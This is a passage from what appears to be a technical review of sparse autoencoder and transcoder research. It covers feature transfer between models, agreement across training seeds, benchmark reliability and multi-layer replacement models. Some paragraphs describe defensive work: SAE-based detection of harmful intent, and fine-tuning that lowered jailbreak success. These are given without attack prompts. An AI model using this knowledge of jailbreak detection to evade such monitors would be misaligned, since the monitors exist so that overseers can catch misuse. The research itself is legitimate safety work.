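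Another benchmark measured whether researchers could change one attribute of an entity without affecting others. In the residual stream, the retrained SAE did better on attributes of cities, and the original did better on attributes of Nobel laureates. For the MLP output, the original did better on both. Gupte and colleagues conclude that retraining may be unnecessary. But they scored every SAE on the pruned network, so their comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the original SAE lost through pruning. Retraining with a second seed would show how much the scores vary by chance.

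Moving an SAE to a network of a different size is harder, because its features have the wrong number of coordinates. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, solved this by learning two maps between a small network A and a larger network B from the same family:

x_B ≈ P↑x_A + b↑

x_A ≈ P↓x_B + b↓

Each map is trained to predict one network's activations from the other's on the same tokens, with a penalty that makes the two maps approximately undo each other. A's SAE can then be applied to B by converting B's activation to A's coordinates, running the SAE, and converting the result back. The conversions are just matrix multiplications and offsets, so they can be combined with the SAE's encoder and decoder to give a new SAE for B. If the original encoder and decoder matrices are U and D, the new ones are UP↓ and P↑D.

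The moved SAEs were better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on B. In the Gemma pair (2 and 9 billion parameters), the fraction of variance unexplained doubled from 0.21 to 0.42. Part of the problem is that the moved dictionary can't span more dimensions than A has. When it is moved from GPT-2 Small (768 dimensions) to GPT-2 Medium (1,024), it leaves at least 256 dimensions uncovered.

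The moved SAE is more useful as a starting point. When Chen and colleagues trained it further on Pythia-160M, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less compute than an SAE trained from scratch, even counting the compute for the maps. Its features also changed direction less during training than those of a randomly initialised SAE. However, starting from a moved SAE makes any later match between the two networks' features weaker evidence that both networks use them, for the same reason that a shared seed weakens the evidence from matches between layers.

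Chen and colleagues then looked at which kinds of features transferred well. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed features that fired on every version as structural and the others as semantic. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. In a separate test, the researchers transferred directions that make a model answer in a particular language. This worked for some languages and failed for others, and the results were better for more common languages.

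### How an average hides a missing feature

An SAE can lack a feature with almost no effect on its average scores. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100 and an SAE leaves 20% of it unexplained. The SAE has no feature for refusal, which occurs on one token in 1,000 and contributes a squared length of 50 when present. Adding a perfect refusal feature would lower the average squared error by 50/1,000 = 0.05, which reduces the unexplained variance from 20% to 19.95%. But on the tokens where the network refuses, the SAE is missing a large part of the activation.

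The average next-token loss has the same weakness. If losing a feature raises the loss by 2 on one token in 1,000, the average rises by only 0.002. Rescaling it as "loss recovered" shrinks the difference further. This may be why Yeo and colleagues found similar recovery scores for two SAEs that differed clearly on the refusal direction. The large share of variance along PC1 can also hide missing features, but rarity would hide them even if every direction had the same variance.

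The choice of training text can also determine which features an SAE learns, because it changes how rare each feature is. An SAE has a limited number of features, so training favours those that lower the average loss most. The refusal feature would lower it by 0.05, less than a feature with a squared length of only 6 that occurs on one token in 100. In chat data where refusal occurs on one token in 20, the network would represent refusal no more strongly, but the refusal feature would lower the average loss by 2.5, so training would strongly favour it.

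### Training on the right text

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues also studied how training data affect an SAE's reconstruction of the refusal direction. Yeo and colleagues credit them with showing that SAEs trained on chat conversations reconstruct a chat model's activations more faithfully, and chose the same dataset of conversations for this reason. The results for Gemma are consistent with this finding.

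A more general idea is to avoid text that the network can't handle well. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected in *FaithfulSAE* that SAEs disagree across seeds partly because their training text is unlike what the network learned from. So they had each network generate its own training data, starting from only the marker that opens a text, which produced about 100 million tokens for most networks. They then trained TopK SAEs with two seeds on each dataset and counted matched features, using one-to-one matching and the usual threshold of 0.7.

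They first compared this text with three collections of instructions and answers, using Pythia models that had no instruction training. The table gives the sharing rates between seeds.

| Training text | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

The model's own text gave the highest agreement in both columns, but in the smaller model only FLAN was clearly worse. Text from the other Pythia model also gave lower agreement, at 68.9% for Pythia-1.4B and 22.9% for Pythia-2.8B. These results support the suspicion, although two seeds per setting are too few to show how much the rates vary by chance.

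Across GPT-2, Gemma 2B and three Llama models, SAEs trained on a model's own text agreed less than those trained on The Pile, a large text collection, by 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points. They also agreed less than SAEs trained on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, for four of the five models. Cho and colleagues suggest that the web collections were diverse enough to cover what the models could represent, while the generated text began with too narrow a range of words.

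The sharing rate in this comparison fell from over 50% in GPT-2 to about 10% in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger difference than changing the text made. The learning rate also differed, from 0.0002 for GPT-2 to 0.00006 for the largest Llama, so network size may not be the only cause. All these SAEs also trained on relatively little data, and Paulo and Belrose found that longer training raises agreement.

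Agreement between seeds is only one reason to choose a dataset. Cho and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE outputs for tasks such as recognising the sentiment or topic of a text. SAEs trained on text generated by the model itself gave the best results in 12 of 18 cases, even though their features agreed less across seeds. In five of seven models, these SAEs also had fewer features that fired on more than 10% of random token sequences. Cho and colleagues call such features fake, but a feature that fires everywhere could reflect something the network really represents on nearly every token.

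### Typos, jailbreaks and new combinations

An SAE may activate more features than usual on unfamiliar text. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *At the Edge of Understanding* with a small character-level GPT-2 that they trained from scratch on simple stories. The stories should contain no typos, so any typo was unfamiliar. When every word contained a typo, the SAE at layer 6 activated nearly 30% more distinct features per text.

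Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra features as spurious concepts in the network. They assume that the SAE approximates the network's representations well, but the SAE also trained only on clean text. Its encoder may therefore activate the wrong features, as an encoder trained on one layer can when applied to the next. They found a similar increase in Llama 3.1 8B. With typos in 5% of the words in exam questions, the model's accuracy also fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The typos clearly affected the network, but that doesn't establish that the extra SAE features were concepts it was using.

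To avoid relying on any single feature, they combined the SAE's reconstruction error with a measure of how unusual its active features are:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median error on training data, zᵢ is a feature's strength, and pᵢ is how often it fires in training. At the same strength, a feature that fires on 1% of training examples adds about twice as much to the score as one that fires on 10%, and one that fires on half of them adds nothing. On the small GPT-2, putting typos in half the words raised the average score from 527.9 to 568.7. Results were stable across SAE seeds, so SAEs trained from different seeds may identify the same inputs as unusual even if they describe them with different features.

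In another experiment, Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama so that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) produced SAE feature strengths closer to those of failed jailbreaks. On 1,988 new prompts, the jailbreak success rate dropped from 46% to 7%, and accuracy on exam questions barely changed. This is better evidence that the features captured something relevant to the network's behaviour. But matching the raw activations might have worked too, so the SAE may not have been necessary.

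Inputs can also be unfamiliar because they combine known concepts in new ways, and features that mix two concepts are especially likely to fail on such inputs. In the earlier example, an SAE limited to one active feature per token had a lower error when it replaced the true direction b with g, halfway between a and b, because b usually occurred with a. Suppose that in new text 80% of tokens contain b alone, 10% contain a alone and 10% contain both. The dictionary with g now has the higher average error, because its error rises from 0.05 to 0.40 while the true dictionary's falls from 0.45 to 0.10.

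Even a correct dictionary may fail on new combinations because of the amortisation gap in its encoder. To tell whether the dictionary or the encoder is at fault, researchers could solve for each new activation's code directly, as Choi and colleagues did with frozen dictionaries. If this gives a good reconstruction with the expected features, the encoder was at fault. Replacement models also struggle with unfamiliar inputs, such as the malware request written in scrambled capitals.

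### One concept in five kinds of question

A more demanding test is whether a feature for an abstract concept works wherever the concept appears. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this with answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered from the information available. They used SAEs with about 131,000 features on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. They looked for single features whose strength at the last token best predicted whether a question was answerable, using 2,000 reading-comprehension questions from the SQuAD dataset.

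For comparison, they trained linear probes on the same questions. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, so it can use any direction, not only those in the SAE's dictionary. At layer 31, the best SAE features were about 80% accurate on new SQuAD questions, and the linear probes were about 90% accurate.

Heindrich and colleagues then applied the SAE features and the linear probe to four other datasets: questions similar to SQuAD, yes/no questions about a passage, equations, some of which used a variable with no given value, and questions about the ages of famous or unknown people. Several SAE features and the probe did well on the equations. Some features matched the probe on the questions similar to SQuAD, and a few did well on the age questions, where the probe did badly. The SAE features did badly on the yes/no questions. Combining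 several features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single feature.

A direct search at layer 20 found good features for the yes/no questions, equations and celebrities, but the search on SQuAD hadn't selected them. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the usual way of choosing features can fail even when good ones exist. Alternatively, the network may have no single feature for answerability. Recognising a famous name and noticing an undefined variable are different tasks, so a correct dictionary might well represent them separately.

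### What probing tests can show

In *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar problem with detecting harmful intent, which matters for safety. They trained classifiers on prompts that included jailbreaks and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak. They had expected a classifier that used only a few SAE features to pick up fewer accidental patterns in the training data than an ordinary linear probe, but the linear probes did better.

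The SAE classifiers did reveal some accidental patterns in the dataset, which the team then removed. Removing them slightly favoured the linear probes, which might otherwise have relied on them. The team cited this result, other failed applications and known flaws in SAEs as reasons to move away from SAE research, at least for a while.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not how well SAEs decompose activations. Even with a perfect set of features, he argued, a classifier restricted to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe.

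A classifier that uses only a few dictionary features could miss harmful prompts even if every feature is perfect. Suppose a dictionary has perfect features for ten harmful topics, and every harmful prompt concerns one of them. A classifier limited to three features can recognise only three topics, while a linear probe can add up all ten directions. Or suppose most harmful prompts in the training data contain the word "hypothetically" and no harmless ones do. A perfect feature for that word may be the best single predictor, but a classifier that relies on it will miss a jailbreak that doesn't contain the word.

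Marks thinks a fairer test is to let people read what the features represent and decide which ones a classifier may use. They could then exclude the feature for "hypothetically" without new data. He and his colleagues earlier removed gender-related features from a classifier meant to predict people's professions. But a simpler method, deleting gendered words from the text, later worked well on the same task, and Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive.

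The DeepMind side accepted that the tasks could have been better chosen, but replied that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs. They would have accepted a slightly worse result, but a large gap suggested to them that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, or that harmful intent isn't a single concept in the network. Training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction would help explain the gap. If that probe matches one trained on the original activations, the information is in the dictionary but spread over many features, as in the example with ten topics. If it does much worse, the SAE has lost the information.

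## Can training be tuned without building a full replacement model?

Choosing a width and sparsity by building a full replacement model for every candidate would take a lot of compute. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report in *CLT-Forge* that a cross-layer transcoder for the small model Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, took 17 hours to train on eight H100 GPUs. Comparing five widths at five sparsity levels would take 25 such runs, or about 3,400 GPU-hours if they averaged the same training time. Draye, Palit and colleagues also tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy.

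A useful theory would let researchers train on one layer, take a few measurements that need little compute, and predict which width, sparsity and loss give features that still work when they replace many layers together. It would only need to rank these training setups correctly, not predict the exact quality of the replacement model. The ranking would also have to hold for setups and networks that weren't used to develop the theory.

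### Why one-layer errors do not simply add

Suppose two transcoders in different layers each leave an error of length 0.3 in the residual stream when used alone. Suppose also that later layers pass errors on unchanged, and that the loss rises by the squared length of the total error. The table gives the loss increase in four cases.

| Directions of the two errors | Layer 1 alone | Layer 2 alone | Sum | Both together |
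|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Same | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Opposite | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Same, and the second error grows to 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The one-layer results are identical in every row, but the joint result ranges from 0 to 0.64. In the last row, the first transcoder's error changes the second's input, and the second does worse on this unfamiliar input. Real layers can also amplify or shrink an error that passes through them.

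Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, measure the departure from simple addition, which they call overinteraction:

overinteraction = loss increase with all layers replaced − sum of the increases with each layer replaced alone

In one experiment, SAE reconstructions replaced the residual stream at four layers of Pythia-1.4B. For ordinary SAEs, the joint damage was much less than the sum of the damage from replacing each layer alone. This means overinteraction was strongly negative, especially at small k. One possible reason is that SAEs at different layers omit the same information. If omitting a feature raises the loss by 0.2 and two SAEs both omit it, the single-layer increases add up to 0.4, but replacing both layers raises the loss by only 0.2. An overinteraction near zero makes the joint damage easier to predict from the single-layer results, but that damage can still be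 large.

### Reconstruction error and scaling laws

Reconstruction error is the obvious candidate for a cheap measure, because researchers already record it and it changes predictably with width and sparsity. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small and GPT-4, the largest with 16 million features. For GPT-4, they fitted the error of a fully trained SAE with n features, k of them active, by the formula

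L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Here L is the FVU. The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider. The second depends only on k, so extra width can't remove it. For 1 million features and k = 32, the formula gives 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.36. Using 16 times as many features lowers this to 0.30, and using four times as many active features lowers it to 0.28. The formula predicts how much a change in width or sparsity will improve the reconstruction. Larger networks needed wider SAEs to reach the same error, so researchers would have to refit the formula for each network.

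Within limits, reconstruction error also predicts how much an SAE damages the network's output. When Gao and colleagues fixed k and varied only the width, the rise in next-token loss followed a power law in the reconstruction error. But they replaced only one layer at a time, and the relationship could break down if they changed k after training. TopK SAEs also damaged the predictions less than other types with the same error. Reconstruction error can therefore be used to rank widths for one type of SAE at one sparsity, but it isn't a safe way to choose the sparsity or the training loss.

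Reconstruction error also does not limit how wide an SAE should be. An SAE of unlimited width with k = 1 could give every activation its own feature and reconstruct it perfectly without finding any structure. A good score on one layer also leaves little room for errors in others. When Gao and colleagues put the 16-million-feature SAE's reconstruction into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to setting the activation to zero, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

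### Benchmark scores

Benchmarks try to measure the usefulness of features more directly. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures, using one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Reconstruction predicted the other scores poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of features so that the smaller groups also have to reconstruct the activation, reconstructed less accurately than TopK SAEs but separated concepts better. Widening most other types improved reconstruction and made features easier to explain, but it also made it harder to isolate a concept in a few features.

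The best sparsity also depended on the measure. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, although scores on two measures of how well features separate concepts were best at values above 400. Some patterns that were clear in Gemma didn't appear in Pythia, possibly because Pythia is smaller and represents the tested concepts less well. The training method that works best on a small network may therefore not be the best for a larger one.

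Before using such scores to tune training, researchers need to know whether the scores are reliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six of the benchmark's measures, including one added after its publication. Three of them matter most here:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few SAE features to recognise a concept, such as the language of a text.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features most related to one class and checks whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for others.
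- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) removes features to make a biased classifier ignore an unwanted attribute, such as gender when it should predict a profession.

Chanin first scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different evaluation seeds. With 50 features removed, its average TPP score was 0.094, but two single scores would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. Scores from a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets varied much less. With five features, the average accuracy was 0.800, and a difference of 0.008 was enough to be reliable. When Chanin removed 500 features, both TPP and SCR scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would suggest that longer training made the SAEs worse.

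Chanin checked the metrics on synthetic data, where the true features were known, by training 35 SAEs with 4,096 features on data built from 16,384. Scores from sparse probing with 16 features had a rank correlation of 0.87 with how well the SAEs recovered the true directions when the probed concepts were combinations of features the SAE had room for. For single features the correlation was only 0.49, partly because almost every SAE scored above 99%. TPP had a correlation of about zero at its usual setting, and SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

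Tuning requires telling similar training recipes apart, which was even harder. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine of the other 27, a different variant scored best with each seed. The best of the benchmark's scores can indicate how well an SAE recovers features in synthetic data, but the evidence comes from single layers and doesn't show that the score predicts the quality of a joint replacement.

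### Agreement, overlap and the shape of the activations

Measuring agreement between seeds takes one extra training run on a single layer. In the synthetic tests of Choi and colleagues, this agreement predicted recovery of the true directions well. New evidence from transcoders suggests that it may also be informative about the network's mechanism. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) defines neuron features as those whose encoder and decoder both closely match those of one neuron in the original MLP. In TopK transcoders trained on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, roughly half to three-quarters of the features shared between seeds were neuron features.

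Neuron features also followed the MLP's response to small input changes much more closely than the other features did. In a released transcoder for the same layer, the alignment between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Neuron features alone reached the same score, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

The sharing rate could still lead researchers to choose too narrow a transcoder. When Shabalin and Piotrowski increased the width from about 32,000 to 1 million features, the number of shared features rose from 9,800 to 22,000, but the rate fell from about 30% to 2%. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger transcoders matched the network's output better. If the same is true of Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders, the rate would rank the widths in the wrong order, and the number of shared features might be a better guide. Both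 measures depend on the training method, however. In the TopK transcoders, many features other than neuron features stayed close to their random starting directions, which is enough to make the features differ between two seeds.

The practical test of restricted isometry, which measures overlap between features likely to fire together, takes even less compute. But penalising overlap made separate runs on Pythia less consistent with each other. Nelson and colleagues also evaluated the test only on single layers, so how it relates to joint quality is unknown.

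Researchers can't use PC1's share of the variance to choose between training recipes, because it describes the activations and is the same for every SAE trained on them. But they can use it to tell when the overall FVU may be misleading.

Similarity between layers also hasn't been shown to predict the right width, sparsity or loss. It might help to decide which layers should share an SAE, but grouping layers by angle worked little better than dividing them into groups of nearly equal size.

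### A worse reconstruction that works better

Poduval and colleagues designed their SAEs for joint replacement and found that the ranking by reconstruction could reverse. They start from the fact that much of a later activation is predictable from an earlier one. For selected layers 1 and 2, they fit a linear map with an offset,

x(2) ≈ Ax(1) + c

and train the second SAE only on the remainder, x(2) − Ax(1) − c. To reconstruct x(2), they apply the map to the reconstruction of x(1) and add the second SAE's output. The second SAE then doesn't have to learn the predictable part again. During a joint replacement, they also subtract the prediction made from the reconstructed first layer. If an early error reaches the second layer in the way the map predicts, this subtraction removes it from the second SAE's input, which stays closer to what that SAE saw in training.

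They compared these residualised SAEs (ReSAEs) with ordinary ones, using BatchTopK and 65,536 features per layer. On Pythia-1.4B, they used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 and four values of k from 40 to 320. The ReSAEs explained 78.0% to 86.4% of the variance, compared with 82.3% to 90.2% for ordinary SAEs. The table shows which kind of SAE did better on each measure at the smallest and largest k.

| Measure on Pythia-1.4B | Better at k = 40 | Better at k = 320 |
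|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Ordinary SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
| Low overlap between decoder directions | ReSAEs | ReSAEs |
| Sparse probing | ReSAEs | Nearly equal |
| Loss when every SAE receives clean activations | ReSAEs | ReSAEs |
| Loss when each SAE receives altered activations | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs |

The last row is the joint test itself, and no other row agrees with it on the winner at both values of k. Explained variance agrees only at k = 40, while overlap and the loss with clean activations agree only at k = 320. Poduval and colleagues suggest that at small k the ReSAEs lose too much of the remainder, and the linear maps can't restore it.

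The test with clean activations is closer to a one-layer test than a joint test, because each reconstruction replaces the whole residual stream and the last one overwrites whatever the earlier ones changed. The test can therefore miss problems that appear when errors carry over from one SAE to the next.

On Gemma-2-9B with k = 160, ReSAEs did better than ordinary SAEs in both tests. Poduval and colleagues chose layers between 2 and 26 at intervals of four, six or eight. In the joint test, ReSAEs raised the loss by 0.743 to 1.093, depending on the interval, while ordinary SAEs raised it by 1.591 to 2.371. With clean activations, ReSAEs raised it by only 0.026 to 0.058. Passing altered activations from one SAE to the next therefore made the ReSAEs' increase in loss more than ten times as large.

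The comparison doesn't fully equalise sparsity. Each SAE has the same k, but a ReSAE reconstruction at the fourth layer also depends on dense linear maps and the features active at the first three layers. ReSAEs also did worse than ordinary SAEs on SCR in Pythia, although Chanin's audit gives little reason to trust that score.

### Original neurons against transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar reversal without learning a dictionary. On each token, they kept only the MLP neurons with the largest positive or negative activations, typically around 50, and set the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, this alone gave poor predictions and an FVU above 1. They then trained a linear map to correct the MLP's output. With this correction, the network's predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original's than with transcoders, although the FVU was substantially higher.

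Giving the correction direct access to the layer's input lowered the FVU but didn't improve the KL divergence. Much of what improves reconstruction therefore seems to have little effect on the network's predictions. The same pattern appeared in other Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. With access to the input, the adjusted neurons had a lower FVU than the transcoders.

But Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the corrections partly to reduce KL divergence, so some of the advantage may come from the training target rather than the neurons. A fairer test would give the transcoders the same extra training. On replacement score, another measure of the whole network, Gemma Scope transcoders with 10 to 100 active features did better than the neurons, meaning their features accounted for more of the computation. A theory therefore has to specify which kind of joint quality it predicts.

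Transcoders can reach the same reconstruction loss while learning different features. In a related experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski initialised some transcoders with encoder rows pointing along neuron directions. These reached the same loss faster than randomly initialised ones. After training, 92% of their features had an encoder cosine similarity above 0.5 with some neuron, compared with 11% after random initialisation.

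### Sharing a sparsity budget across layers

Tuning each layer separately also leaves open how many active features each layer should get. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let all layers of a cross-layer transcoder share one budget of active features. They score each feature by multiplying its strength by the joint length of its decoder vectors, then keep the 360 highest-scoring features on each token. Their network, Qwen3-8B-Base, has 36 layers, so this averages 10 active features per layer. They compared this rule with three others, using a dictionary of 32,768 features per layer.

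| Rule | Active features | FVU | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 |
| Per-Layer TopK, 10 in each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 |

The shared budget gave the best result on both measures, but the order of the other three rules differed between them. JumpReLU had the worst FVU and the second-best replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features. Across the four rules, the rank correlation between low FVU and a high replacement score is only 0.2, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Four rules are too few to estimate the relationship, but they show how sparsity can make a comparison based on FVU unreliable.

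Cross-Layer TopK gave 12 to 14 active features to most of layers 10 to 22, where reconstruction was hardest, and an average of only 0.9 to the last layer. FVU improved in 27 layers but worsened in the last nine, by up to 2.2 percentage points. A researcher who tested only one of those nine layers would have rejected the method, even though it improved the replacement score for the whole network.

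Zhuo and colleagues also found that doubling the width lowered the average FVU by about 11%, and doubling the sparsity budget lowered it by about 9%. These results extend scaling laws to a transcoder that covers all layers, but only for reconstruction, at widths from 8,192 to 32,768 and average sparsity budgets from 5 to 20 per layer.

The replacement score doesn't test the transcoder on altered inputs, because the attribution graph includes error terms that correct each layer. So the results don't show that a full replacement model, with no corrections, would predict text better. Early layers received more active features than their low FVU would suggest, probably because their features can write to every later layer. The shared budget could therefore encourage the shortcuts that make cross-layer transcoders unfaithful.

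### A deciding experiment

Researchers could test all the low-compute measures together by training many recipes on small networks and building the full replacement for each recipe. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M would suit this because each has only 12 layers. Four widths, four values of k and three losses make 48 recipes. The losses could be plain reconstruction, reconstruction with a small penalty on total strength, and reconstruction with a term for the network's output. With two seeds per recipe, each network would need 96 replacement models, or 1,152 single-layer transcoders. Cross-layer transcoders take more compute, so researchers could add them for a smaller set of recipes.

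Researchers would first take the measurements that need little compute, at two or three layers, before looking at any joint results. These should include the error with and without PC1, the loss increase from replacing one layer, sparse probing, overlap between features, and both the rate and the number of features shared between seeds. They could also measure a transcoder's error on disturbed inputs by adding the errors that transcoders make at an earlier layer to its input and seeing how much its own error grows. This would directly test for the problem in the last row of the first table.

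The replacement models would then run without error terms on ordinary held-out text and on unfamiliar text, such as computer code, misspelled prompts and new combinations of familiar concepts. The main score could be KL divergence from the original network. Researchers should also remove features and check whether the original network and the replacement respond in the same way, because a replacement can reach the right output by a shortcut. The tests should include first tokens, since a full replacement has to handle them. Zhuo and colleagues discarded tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of them first tokens, and Shabalin and Piotrowski left out the first two positions.

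Researchers would calculate each low-compute measure's rank correlation with joint quality separately for each value of k. Otherwise, a measure could do well just by tracking k, since more active features give better predictions. Comparing the two seeds would show how much the joint ranking varies by chance, which limits how well any measure can do. Researchers should choose the best measure on one network and test it on the other. If they tried ten useless, independent measures, each with a 5% chance of looking good, at least one would look good about 40% of the time.

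Researchers would then use the winning measure to choose a recipe for a larger network, perhaps with 2 billion parameters, using only one-layer runs. They would build a full replacement with that recipe and compare it with two others, one built with a standard recipe and one with the recipe that gave the best replacement on the small networks. The second comparison matters most, because copying a recipe from a small network requires no theory. The adjusted neurons would also be a useful baseline, provided every method received the same training on the network's output.

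If no one-layer measure passed, researchers could try replacing three neighbouring layers. This would expose the later transcoders to altered inputs while using a small fraction of the compute needed for a full replacement model. A cross-layer transcoder for three layers has nine encoder and decoder matrices, compared with 702 for all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base.
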